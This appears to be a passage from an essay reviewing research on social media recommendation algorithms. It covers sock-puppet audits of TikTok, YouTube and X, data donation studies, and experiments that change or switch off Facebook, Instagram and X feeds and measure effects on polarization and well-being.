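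An official also said that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the non-personalized feed that the DSA requires, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). TikTok could cite that figure as proof that people prefer its algorithm, or the Commission as proof that an optional alternative protects almost nobody.

Neither TikTok case had reached a final decision by early November, and the Commission had not fined TikTok under any of its five sets of preliminary findings. TikTok can now examine the evidence and respond. It could also avoid a fine by offering changes that satisfy the Commission, as it did in an earlier case about advertising.

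TikTok's published risk report has the same weakness as Meta's prevalence metric. The company tries to break up runs of similar videos that its rules allow but that might be harmful in bulk. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that TikTok supports its "Medium" rating of the remaining risk partly with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Those figures don't show whether a sad teenager is still getting repeated permitted videos about sadness. Isola also found little in the report about what the feed serves after someone watches a first video of this kind, how often similar ones follow, or whether they become more extreme.

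## Audits with automated test accounts

TikTok's risk report contains little about what its feed shows someone after a first sad video, but an outsider can find out by opening an account, watching such a video and recording what comes next. Facebook's researchers did much the same by hand with the test accounts Carol Smith and Karen Jones. Academics and journalists now use software to run dozens of such accounts at once, and one team ran 100,000. They use the term "sock puppet" for a test account, usually automated, that imitates a user so that researchers can record what the platform shows it.

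In a 2014 paper, *Auditing Algorithms*, Christian Sandvig and co-authors described five ways to audit an algorithm. Researchers can read its code, ask users about their experience, send the platform a long series of queries, build sock puppets (automated accounts that pose as users), or recruit real people to carry out the tests. Sock puppets give the auditor the most control over behaviour, because a script can repeat the same actions on many accounts without deviating.

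### How an audit works

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok's "Not Interested" button works. They did a small trial run with cooking videos.

They began with accounts that TikTok had no obvious reason to treat differently. On each simulated phone, they reset the advertising identifier, skipped TikTok's questions about interests and denied the app access to the contact list. One account then built up a history by searching for cooking, watching 25 of the results and going through 200 videos in the main feed, playing the cooking ones to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds.

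Next the researchers cloned that account. They recorded the messages in which the app reports viewing to TikTok, altered them to look as though they came from new accounts, and sent them again, so TikTok had the same feed history on file for every clone. Running the same script on a second account wouldn't have produced a match, because TikTok would have offered it different videos. In a separate check, they requested the next 200 videos for an original account, four clones and three fresh accounts, without reporting any viewing back. The clones got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than the fresh accounts.

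Six clones then went through 200 more videos each, differing only in how they responded to cooking. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a language model, classified each video from its description, its hashtags and the uploader's profile. On cooking, it agreed with the majority of four human raters 94% of the time, though it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. Such misses lower the count in every group, so they distort a comparison between groups less than an estimate of how much cooking TikTok shows.

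| What the two accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Watched them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

The accounts that pressed the button ended up with about as much cooking as an account with no history at all.

Two accounts are comparable if they differ only in the behaviour under test. They need the same history, kind of device and location, and must run at the same time because a feed changes with the news. Even then, TikTok will show them different videos because its feed is partly random, so an auditor needs several copies of each account to measure how much the feeds of identical accounts differ by chance.

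For a related reason, 400 videos from two accounts are weaker evidence than 400 independent observations. Each video an account watches affects what it gets next, but the significance test Kaplan and colleagues used treats all 400 as independent. The gap between 122 and 19 is too big for this to matter much. It could matter with smaller gaps, so it is worth checking how many accounts an audit used as well as how many videos.

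Auditors also have to confirm that the platform has picked up the interest they meant to signal. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) tested whether TikTok orders comments differently for left-leaning and right-leaning users. In the pilot, accounts that only watched partisan election videos didn't get noticeably partisan feeds. The researchers then had accounts first search for channels such as Fox News or MSNBC, and 17 of 20 passed a check that their feeds matched the intended leaning. Among those 17, left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw nearly the same comments, but in a very different order on a quarter of the videos. If the researchers had relied on passive watching and skipped the check, they could easily have concluded that TikTok doesn't personalize comments.

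### The dispute over YouTube's rabbit holes

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century." On this view, anyone who kept following its recommendations would see increasingly extreme videos.

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and co-authors made an early attempt to map how YouTube's recommendations could lead users to extreme channels. They used accounts with no viewing history to trace which videos and channels YouTube recommended alongside which others. About 5% of the paths led from moderate to extreme channels, as Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues report in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022). Ribeiro's team also tracked where users commented and found that a significant share had moved from moderate to extreme channels over time.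 These results don't settle whether recommendations caused that movement, because the test accounts gave YouTube no history to base recommendations on and the comments don't show why users moved.

Haroon's team dealt with the missing history by training 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The software then recorded the YouTube homepage and followed the "up next" suggestion for 20 steps. The researchers scored each video's politics from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) by looking at who had shared it on Twitter and which well-known partisans those people followed.

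The journal version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), reported that the first homepage video matched the puppet's own category 58% of the time for very-left puppets and 65.5% for very-right ones. Along the trail of suggestions, very-right puppets were recommended 37% more very-right videos by the end than at the start, while very-left puppets saw little change. But the like-minded videos hardly became more extreme, as their average ideology score went from +0.77 to +0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left.

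The 2022 preprint concluded from an audit of the same size that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content," but the later journal version reported no meaningful increase in extremity. With enough bots, even a shift as small as 0.02 on a two-unit scale is statistically significant.

They were still worried about 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled as conspiracist, white identitarian, alt-right and so on. The share of suggestions that led to these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the puppets encountered at least one. The list also includes socialists and religious conservatives, so these puppets had not necessarily encountered a neo-Nazi channel.

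The suggestions were also concentrated among a minority of the puppets. The counts come to about 90,000 suggestions, or 0.9 per puppet. If YouTube had distributed them at random, about 59% of the puppets would have received at least one. Only 36% did, and they received an average of about 2.5 each. An overall rate such as Meta's prevalence metric doesn't reveal this kind of clustering.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, objected that audits of this kind don't show what a viewer would have watched if they had ignored every recommendation, which might have been just as partisan. They drew 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 93 came from the roughly 1% of histories in which the news was largely far-right, and the rest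 were centrist.

For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos. One then carried on with whatever the real person had watched next. The other three, the "counterfactual bots", followed simple rules: take the top "up next" suggestion, pick at random from the sidebar, or pick at random from the homepage. Subtraction gives what the researchers call the user's preference:

$$\text{preference}=y_{\text{user}}-y_{\text{rule}}$$

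Here $y$ is how partisan the watched videos were. A positive result means the person watched videos that were more partisan than those the recommender would have supplied.

The difference was small for people with centrist histories. It was positive for those with far-right histories, and it grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. Each extra far-right video added 0.002 to 0.003 to the difference, other things being equal. Thirty of them would add 0.06 to 0.09, which is about one standard deviation of the scores across all videos (0.08). The difference changed little as the bots kept watching.

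In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a centrist watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of the new videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

| | Ribeiro and co-authors | Haroon and colleagues | Hosseinmardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing history | None | 100 videos from one political category | 60 videos that a real person had watched |
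| Size | A map of channels and videos | 100,000 sock puppets | 1,304 runs based on 125 histories |
| Main comparison | Moderate and extreme channels | Early and late suggestions; different categories of puppet | The same person's next 60 videos |
| Main result | About 5% of paths led to extreme channels | Like-minded suggestions, hardly more extreme over time | Suggestions less partisan than the person's own viewing |

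The last two results mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A hypothetical viewer watches 60 videos, 30 of them far-right. A bot with her history follows the "up next" recommendations and gets 15 far-right videos, while a bot with no history gets 1. YouTube is giving her much more far-right video than it gives a newcomer, but less than she already watches. Whether that counts as radicalizing her depends on which comparison you care about.

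The term "preference" is also too strong. The real person chose her videos partly from YouTube's suggestions, so $y_{\text{user}}$ already includes some of the recommender's influence. And a bot that picks from the sidebar at random behaves nothing like a partisan who scans it for the most partisan item. The subtraction measures the difference between following recommendations blindly and using YouTube normally. To separate the algorithm's effect from the person's own tastes, researchers would need someone who used YouTube without recommendations, and even her tastes might have been shaped by earlier ones.

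Still, the experiment is good evidence, at least for the YouTube of early 2023, against the original rabbit-hole story, in which YouTube leads passive viewers to videos they wouldn't otherwise have watched. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and claimed to have cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The early critics may have been right about the earlier system, but as Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out, nobody can rebuild it to check.

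Researchers disagree about which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. Haroon and colleagues interpreted their results as a sign of right-wing bias, partly because puppets given an even mix of left and right videos got mostly right-leaning homepages. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports the opposite, based on an experiment with 360 bots.

Nearly all of this work concerns American politics. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) instead started from a worry among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian. The researchers built sock puppets that behaved like children, and students in Bishkek labelled the language of 10,741 videos. An account that watched Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz suggestions than a new account. This is an odd failure for a system that is supposed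 to learn from users' behaviour. Earlier auditors, who had to decide what to look for before they ran their bots, had not noticed it.

### Lingering, skipping and "Not Interested"

TikTok is in some ways better suited to these audits than YouTube, because its feed plays one video after another and the user mostly stays or swipes. In July 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on an experiment with more than 100 automated TikTok accounts. Reporters assigned each bot interests, which it signalled only by lingering on certain videos or rewatching them. One bot paused on sad content. After 224 videos, or about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about sadness or depression.

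TikTok replied that the bots weren't representative, because real people have varied interests. That is true of most people on most days, but it is less reassuring about someone who has just gone through a break-up and watches only break-up videos all evening.

The accounts in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment reached lower levels. After the searches, cooking and sports betting each made up 44.5% of the next 200 videos, and fitness made up 38%. Accounts with no history got 8.5% cooking, 1.5% sports betting and 1.5% fitness, so the change was still large. The researchers then ran the test of disinterest five times for each topic. Skipping and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced the unwanted videos, and the button reduced them significantly more in 10 of the 15 runs.

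The researchers also tested for relapse. After showing disinterest in a topic for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching it while their twins kept showing disinterest. They counted a relapse if the account that went back then got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
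| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The control was weakest when the user's behaviour contradicted her earlier request. Some relapse is desirable in a feed that responds to its user, since people change their minds, but it's a problem for someone trying to give up gambling who has one bad night.

These results seem to conflict with the European Commission's complaint that TikTok gives more weight to viewing time than to requests to see less of something. The accounts that pressed the button had first watched each video on the topic, so TikTok had evidence of their interest as well as their requests to see less. In the cooking trial, the requests clearly outweighed the viewing. But a script presses the button every time, while a person may press it twice and forget, especially as TikTok puts it behind the share menu or a long press on the video. The Commission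 could therefore be right about people who use the button occasionally, even if its complaint doesn't hold for accounts that use it constantly.

Many users say the button does nothing. Kaplan and colleagues don't dismiss this complaint, arguing that a control can have a statistically clear effect and still fall short of what people expect. Someone who asks for no more diet videos and gets half as many will reasonably feel that TikTok has ignored her.

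### Politics on TikTok and X

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days and met more than 80,000 different videos. A language model decided, from the text and soundtrack of each video, whether an account should watch, like and bookmark it or move on. In one part of the audit, eight accounts per topic started with 25 videos on a polarizing subject, half of the accounts on each side of the argument. Over the next 15 days, TikTok showed each group of eight this many videos on its topic:

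| Topic | Videos |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

For climate change and vaccines, TikTok steered the accounts away from the subject and towards cooking, the reverse of a rabbit hole. However, the script also made every account watch, like and bookmark any cooking video that came up, which signalled an interest in cooking. The researchers answer that popularity alone can't explain the pattern, since vaccine and politics hashtags are about equally popular on TikTok but the feed treated them very differently.

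Accounts that had started with debunking videos received about eight videos on the flat-earth theory on average, so nearly all of the 735 went to accounts that had started with videos in favour of it. TikTok seems to have stopped recommending the subject to the first group while continuing to recommend it to the second.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 week-long runs, completed during the campaign with accounts placed in New York, Texas and Georgia. Partisan accounts first watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks, TikTok made about 284,000 recommendations to the accounts. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the other side. Most of the imbalance came from videos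 attacking a party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%.

Likes, comments, plays and follower counts didn't fully explain why TikTok's recommendations skewed toward Republican videos that year. The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had followed these measures, and the actual skew was substantially larger than the models predicted. TikTok also records how long each person watches, which the audit couldn't observe, so engagement may still explain the skew. The researchers estimated how strong a hidden signal would have to be to remove the skew, but they say they can't identify the cause. They also had transcripts for only about a quarter of the recommendations, so most of the feed went unclassified.

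Pecher and colleagues found a lean in the other direction. In January 2026, four accounts that watched videos from both sides of US politics were shown mostly videos opposing the right, and the imbalance grew slightly over nine days. Four accounts is a very small sample. One possible explanation for both audits' results is that attacks on whoever holds the White House do well, since a Democrat held it in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, but neither team tested this.

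Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 sock puppets on X for six weeks around the 2024 election. According to Yan and Wu's summary, both left- and right-leaning accounts saw mainly content from their own side. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) report in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* that right-leaning authors gained the most from the posts that X inserts from accounts a user doesn't follow.

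Efstratiou's team offered an explanation for a similar skew in real users' feeds from February 2023. Right-leaning authors posted more agitating material and got more attention from Elon Musk, the platform's owner. The right's advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for these differences, as well as for verification and other aspects of how people posted. If agitation is the main reason, the skew is a by-product of ranking for engagement. Musk's attention is harder to treat as neutral, because an owner who replies mostly to one side introduces political bias himself.

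### Bots and people

A bot has no welfare, so it can't regret an evening on TikTok or be harmed by 224 videos about depression. Bots built from Ruth's log and Dan's would behave identically, although Ruth gains far more from each session than Dan does. An audit can establish that a feed will serve a run of diet videos to an account that lingers on them, but finding out whether those videos hurt anybody requires studying people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, for example, describes experiments in which people chose among real YouTube videos from a slanted or a balanced set of suggestions. Brief exposure to the slanted set did little to polarize them.

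Scripts also behave in ways that people rarely do, such as watching 100 political videos for exactly 30 seconds each. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a common criticism that a recommender reflects what it has learned from users, so an audit that doesn't account for users' behaviour can't show what the algorithm amplifies. Some auditors respond by making their bots more lifelike. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used real viewing histories, though they compressed months of viewing into two or three days and can't rule out that the speed affected the results. Other auditors use artificial behaviour deliberately. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know what one button does, and a consistent script is better for that than a typical user.

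The second reply holds for claims about how a feed responds to a given behaviour, but not for claims about how many people get such a feed. The finding that 36% of sock puppets encountered a problematic channel applies to puppets that follow every suggestion, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click.

Platforms might also spot the bots. Most forbid automated accounts in their terms of service, and one that recognized an auditor could ban the account or, worse for the research, quietly show it a different feed. Each of the 360 YouTube bots had a common American name and its own phone number. TikTok banned none of the 68 accounts in Pecher and colleagues' audit, but this is only mildly reassuring, since an unbanned account may still get special treatment. Pecher and colleagues concede that TikTok may treat any new account differently, for instance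 by testing a wider range of videos on it.

Audits also go out of date. Each one describes a single version of an algorithm, often during a single news cycle, and the platform may have changed the weights several times by the time a journal publishes the result. In response, Haroon and colleagues built a website that publishes what YouTube recommends to left, moderate and right sock puppets each day. Repeated measurement of this kind would make it much easier to distinguish a lasting skew from the effects of a busy month in politics, but someone has to keep funding it and running the bots.

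### New Mexico's decoys

To build a lawsuit against Meta, investigators for New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened Facebook and Instagram accounts in the names of invented children aged 14 and under. According to the state's complaint, filed in December 2023, the accounts received sexual images that the investigators hadn't looked for, suggestions to join unmoderated groups, and approaches from adults who wanted explicit pictures.

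Investigators ran these decoy accounts themselves and were looking for harm. The design is weak by the standards of the academic audits. The investigators had no matched adult accounts for comparison, so the decoys can't show whether Meta's systems treated children any worse than others. A handful of profiles also can't show how many real children in New Mexico had the same experience. The adults who wrote to the decoys also caused some of what happened, and a recommender is only partly responsible for that, by suggesting whom to contact or which group to join.

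But a misrepresentation case doesn't need most of those things. If a company tells parents that it keeps sexual material and predatory adults away from children, a single realistic test account that encounters both is a counterexample. The decoys were therefore much stronger evidence for the jury's finding that Meta had misled people about safety than for its finding that Meta had harmed children's mental health, since no child was behind the accounts.

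The decoys also gave the state specific examples to put in its complaint, and its investigators could collect them without asking Meta for anything.

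## Surveys and experiments with real users

Some researchers have asked users to rate their feeds, because a bot can record what a feed shows but not whether users think it was worth seeing. Others have changed people's feeds, or paid people to leave a platform, and then measured their moods and opinions.

### Two timelines, one reader

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets Twitter was choosing for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their personalized timeline and covered the page so they couldn't read it yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, usually about 20, in an order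 that mixed the two timelines.

For each tweet, she rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions she felt, and said whether she wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, she also said whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether it made her feel better or worse about her "out-group", the people on the other side from her.

The main differences between the timelines, in standard deviations, were:

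| Engagement timeline compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

A standard deviation here measures how much the ratings of chronological tweets varied. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement timeline was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The algorithm also picked tweets with more out-group animosity (+0.24). Its picks left readers feeling worse about their out-group (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08).

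Users preferred the algorithm's tweets only slightly to those in the chronological timeline. The difference of 0.06 is like users preferring the algorithm's choice in 52% of comparisons, and for political tweets they preferred it in only about 45%. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Users' behavior therefore didn't match their stated preferences, at least about politics.

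Milli's team had expected the algorithm's choices to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether users come back. Readers did feel slightly happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Their ratings count against the defence that some people enjoy an argument, although readers may have told researchers they wanted less political hostility because that seemed the respectable answer.

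The team then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user said she most wanted. It contained less anger and less out-group animosity than the engagement timeline. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers felt no better about the other side than after the engagement timeline.

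Ranking by stated preference may not inevitably show users more of their own political side. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without animosity, hostility fell sharply and users didn't see more of their own side. They also cite research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and co-authors, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people's own group. The results may differ because people favour their own political side more deliberately than their own race or religion.

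The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a survey isn't much like scrolling. Paul Bouchaud and co-authors, who collected timelines from volunteers at around the same time, also found that the algorithm favoured emotional tweets, which makes it less likely that the result was specific to one sample. A harder problem is that the algorithm also partly shapes the chronological timeline, because people often follow accounts it has shown them. The comparison may therefore understate the algorithm's influence.

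### Feeds that users hand over

In data donation, users give researchers a record of their own feeds or activity, either by exporting it or through a browser extension. Milli's audit used this method to take a single snapshot, but an extension can keep collecting data for months if the platform doesn't block it.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a YouTube extension called RegretsReporter that let volunteers flag videos they wished they hadn't watched. About 37,000 people took part in the research for its 2021 report, and 71% of the videos they flagged had come from YouTube's recommendations. YouTube said in 2018 that recommendations drove about 70% of all watch time, so on those figures they produced roughly their share of the regrets. Mozilla's comparison with search is more informative. Volunteers were 40% more likely to flag a recommended video than one they had searched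 for.

People who installed RegretsReporter probably have more regrets than most users, so the project can't show how common regret is on YouTube. Self-selection matters less when researchers compare volunteers with each other. In a second project, reported in 2022, Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to different YouTube controls. "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. The bots that pressed TikTok's "Not Interested" button had much more success, but they pressed it every time.

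Researchers studying TikTok mostly ask users to download and share their own activity files. Savvas Zannettou and co-authors obtained records of 9.2 million recommended videos from 347 people this way, and found that daily use tended to rise the longer someone had been on the app. But the sample left out people who got bored and deleted TikTok, because they no longer had an account to donate data from. Few people agree to donate their data. The 2025 survey of TikTok addiction, for example, obtained usage data from only about 7% of its respondents.

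Donated records are best at showing how people reached content. Milli and colleagues cite studies of real YouTube users, which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. That fits the bot experiments in which far-right viewers chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have recommended.

### Switching the algorithm off

Researchers have to change a feed to find out what it does to people over months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind that Meta allowed during the 2020 US election. The researchers put a random group of consenting users on reverse-chronological feeds for three months and left the rest on their normal feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton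 SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) describes the terms of the collaboration. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, thought the studies were rigorous. But according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), he also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

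People on the chronological feed used the apps less. On Facebook, participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time a day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. That is a drop of about a fifth, the 20% fall mentioned at the start. The chronological feed also raised the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources from about 2.6% to 4.4%, and lowered the share of uncivil posts from 3.2% to 1.8%. Facebook's normal ranking was therefore showing people less content from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil posts.

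None of this detectably changed what people thought. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarization over issues, on political knowledge, or on affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters. Two companion experiments on Facebook gave similar results:

- Researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. Political news fell by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%. People knew less about the news but were no less polarized.
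- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

These large, careful experiments are evidence against the idea that a few months of Facebook's ranking makes Americans more hostile to each other. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of the years of ranking that came before. The participants' friends also stayed on ranked feeds, and publishers and politicians kept writing for the algorithm. If the harm comes from what people post to rank highly, as the Polish party told Facebook, turning off ranking for some readers won't remove it.

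A chronological feed is an odd baseline for another reason. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election?* argues that people built their lists of friends, pages and groups assuming that ranking would hide most of the posts. Without ranking, they see everything, and whoever posts most dominates the feed.

### The emergency measures

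In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the feed Guess and colleagues had treated as normal wasn't Facebook's usual one. Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues hadn't reported them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi's team found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March.

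That could make Facebook's algorithm look better at filtering untrustworthy content than it usually was. For a rough estimate, suppose the changes cut the normal feed's share of untrustworthy content by the full 24% for the whole experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed at all. Without them, the normal feed's share would have been about 3.4% instead of 2.6%, still below the chronological feed's 4.4%. The real distortion was probably smaller, if the two datasets are comparable, because the drop began about 40 days into a 90-day experiment. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that they and Guess's team measured untrustworthiness differently, and claim only that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the result.

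No such calculation is possible for polarization, because for about half of the experiment the researchers compared a chronological feed with one that Facebook had cleaned up. Facebook's ordinary ranking might have been more polarizing than either.

The original researchers replied with a letter in *Science*. They had already warned in their paper that the results might have differed with another ranking system. That warning doesn't fully answer the objection, because readers couldn't learn from it that the comparison feed changed partway through the study. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much, Courthouse News reports. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could change its ranking to influence a study, since academics register their plans in advance but platforms don't register changes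 to their algorithms. They don't accuse Meta of doing this.

### Switching it on

Three years later, in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X without asking the company. X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers paid people to use one or the other for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Many of the 4,965 Americans who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test what happens when someone turns the algorithm on.

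The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. People who moved to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republicans' policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People who switched the algorithm off didn't shift the other way, and the estimate for that group is precise enough to rule out an opposite effect of the same size.

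Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by whom people followed. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological one, and 27% more from political activists. It also favoured conservative posts. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Turning off the algorithm doesn't undo those follows, so the activists' posts would also appear in their chronological feeds. By the end of the study, those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

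The two groups also differed from the start, since people on the chronological feed had chosen it. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed are unusually sensitive to a ranked one.

If their explanation is right, switching off an algorithm is a poor way to measure the effects it has already had. This weakens one reading of the Meta experiments, but it doesn't explain why they found no change in polarization, because polarization on X didn't change in either direction.

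The experiment shows that a deployed feed changed its users' opinions and habits, which the simulations of preference shifts could only suggest. The users' move to the right isn't a loss of welfare, and a conservative may consider it an improvement. The experiment also doesn't show that the new opinions made people easier to engage, or that the algorithm promoted conservative posts for that reason.

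### Moving the hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one thing about the feed, whereas switching a whole algorithm on or off changes hundreds at once. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and gave them a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feed and reordered it in about three seconds. *Science* published the experiment in 2025.

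A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working together. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about 11% of the average feed. After three days of normal use, one group of participants had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, another group had extra hostile posts inserted at random positions as they scrolled. Each experiment had a control group with unchanged feeds.

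| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The true change in warmth with fewer hostile posts is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the two experiments found changes of nearly equal size in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if the posts had no effect. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension changing anything, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

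Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. This implies that warmth has been falling by only about 0.7 degrees a year, so the comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is. The effect on emotions was brief. The day after the experiment ended, participants didn't report having felt significantly more or less angry or sad over the week. Nobody has yet tested how long the change in warmth lasts.

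Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed to Northeastern University that they hadn't removed any posts, partly because of concerns about censorship. A platform could copy the method, but the experiment was too small to show whether doing so would reduce engagement. Neither version significantly changed time on X, likes or reposts. People reposted 0.46% of posts when they saw fewer hostile ones and 0.74% without the change, a drop of more than a third that could still be chance. A company testing on millions of users can detect losses that an experiment on 1,256 people would miss. When Facebook demoted posts that users considered bad for the world, it detected a fall in visits and chose a weaker version.

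### Leaving

In the most drastic experiments, people stop using the platform altogether. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and co-authors paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with family and friends. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

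Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and others repeated the 2018 experiment as part of the 2020 election project, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control group did so for one. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* reports a French experiment, modelled on the 2018 one, that tested whether the findings held outside America.

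| Experiment | Well-being after leaving | Polarization after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US, 2018 | +0.09 | Lower on policy issues; no significant change in feelings towards the other party |
| Facebook, US, 2020 | +0.06 | No significant change |
| Instagram, US, 2020 | +0.04 | No significant change |
| Facebook, France | Better | Essentially no change |

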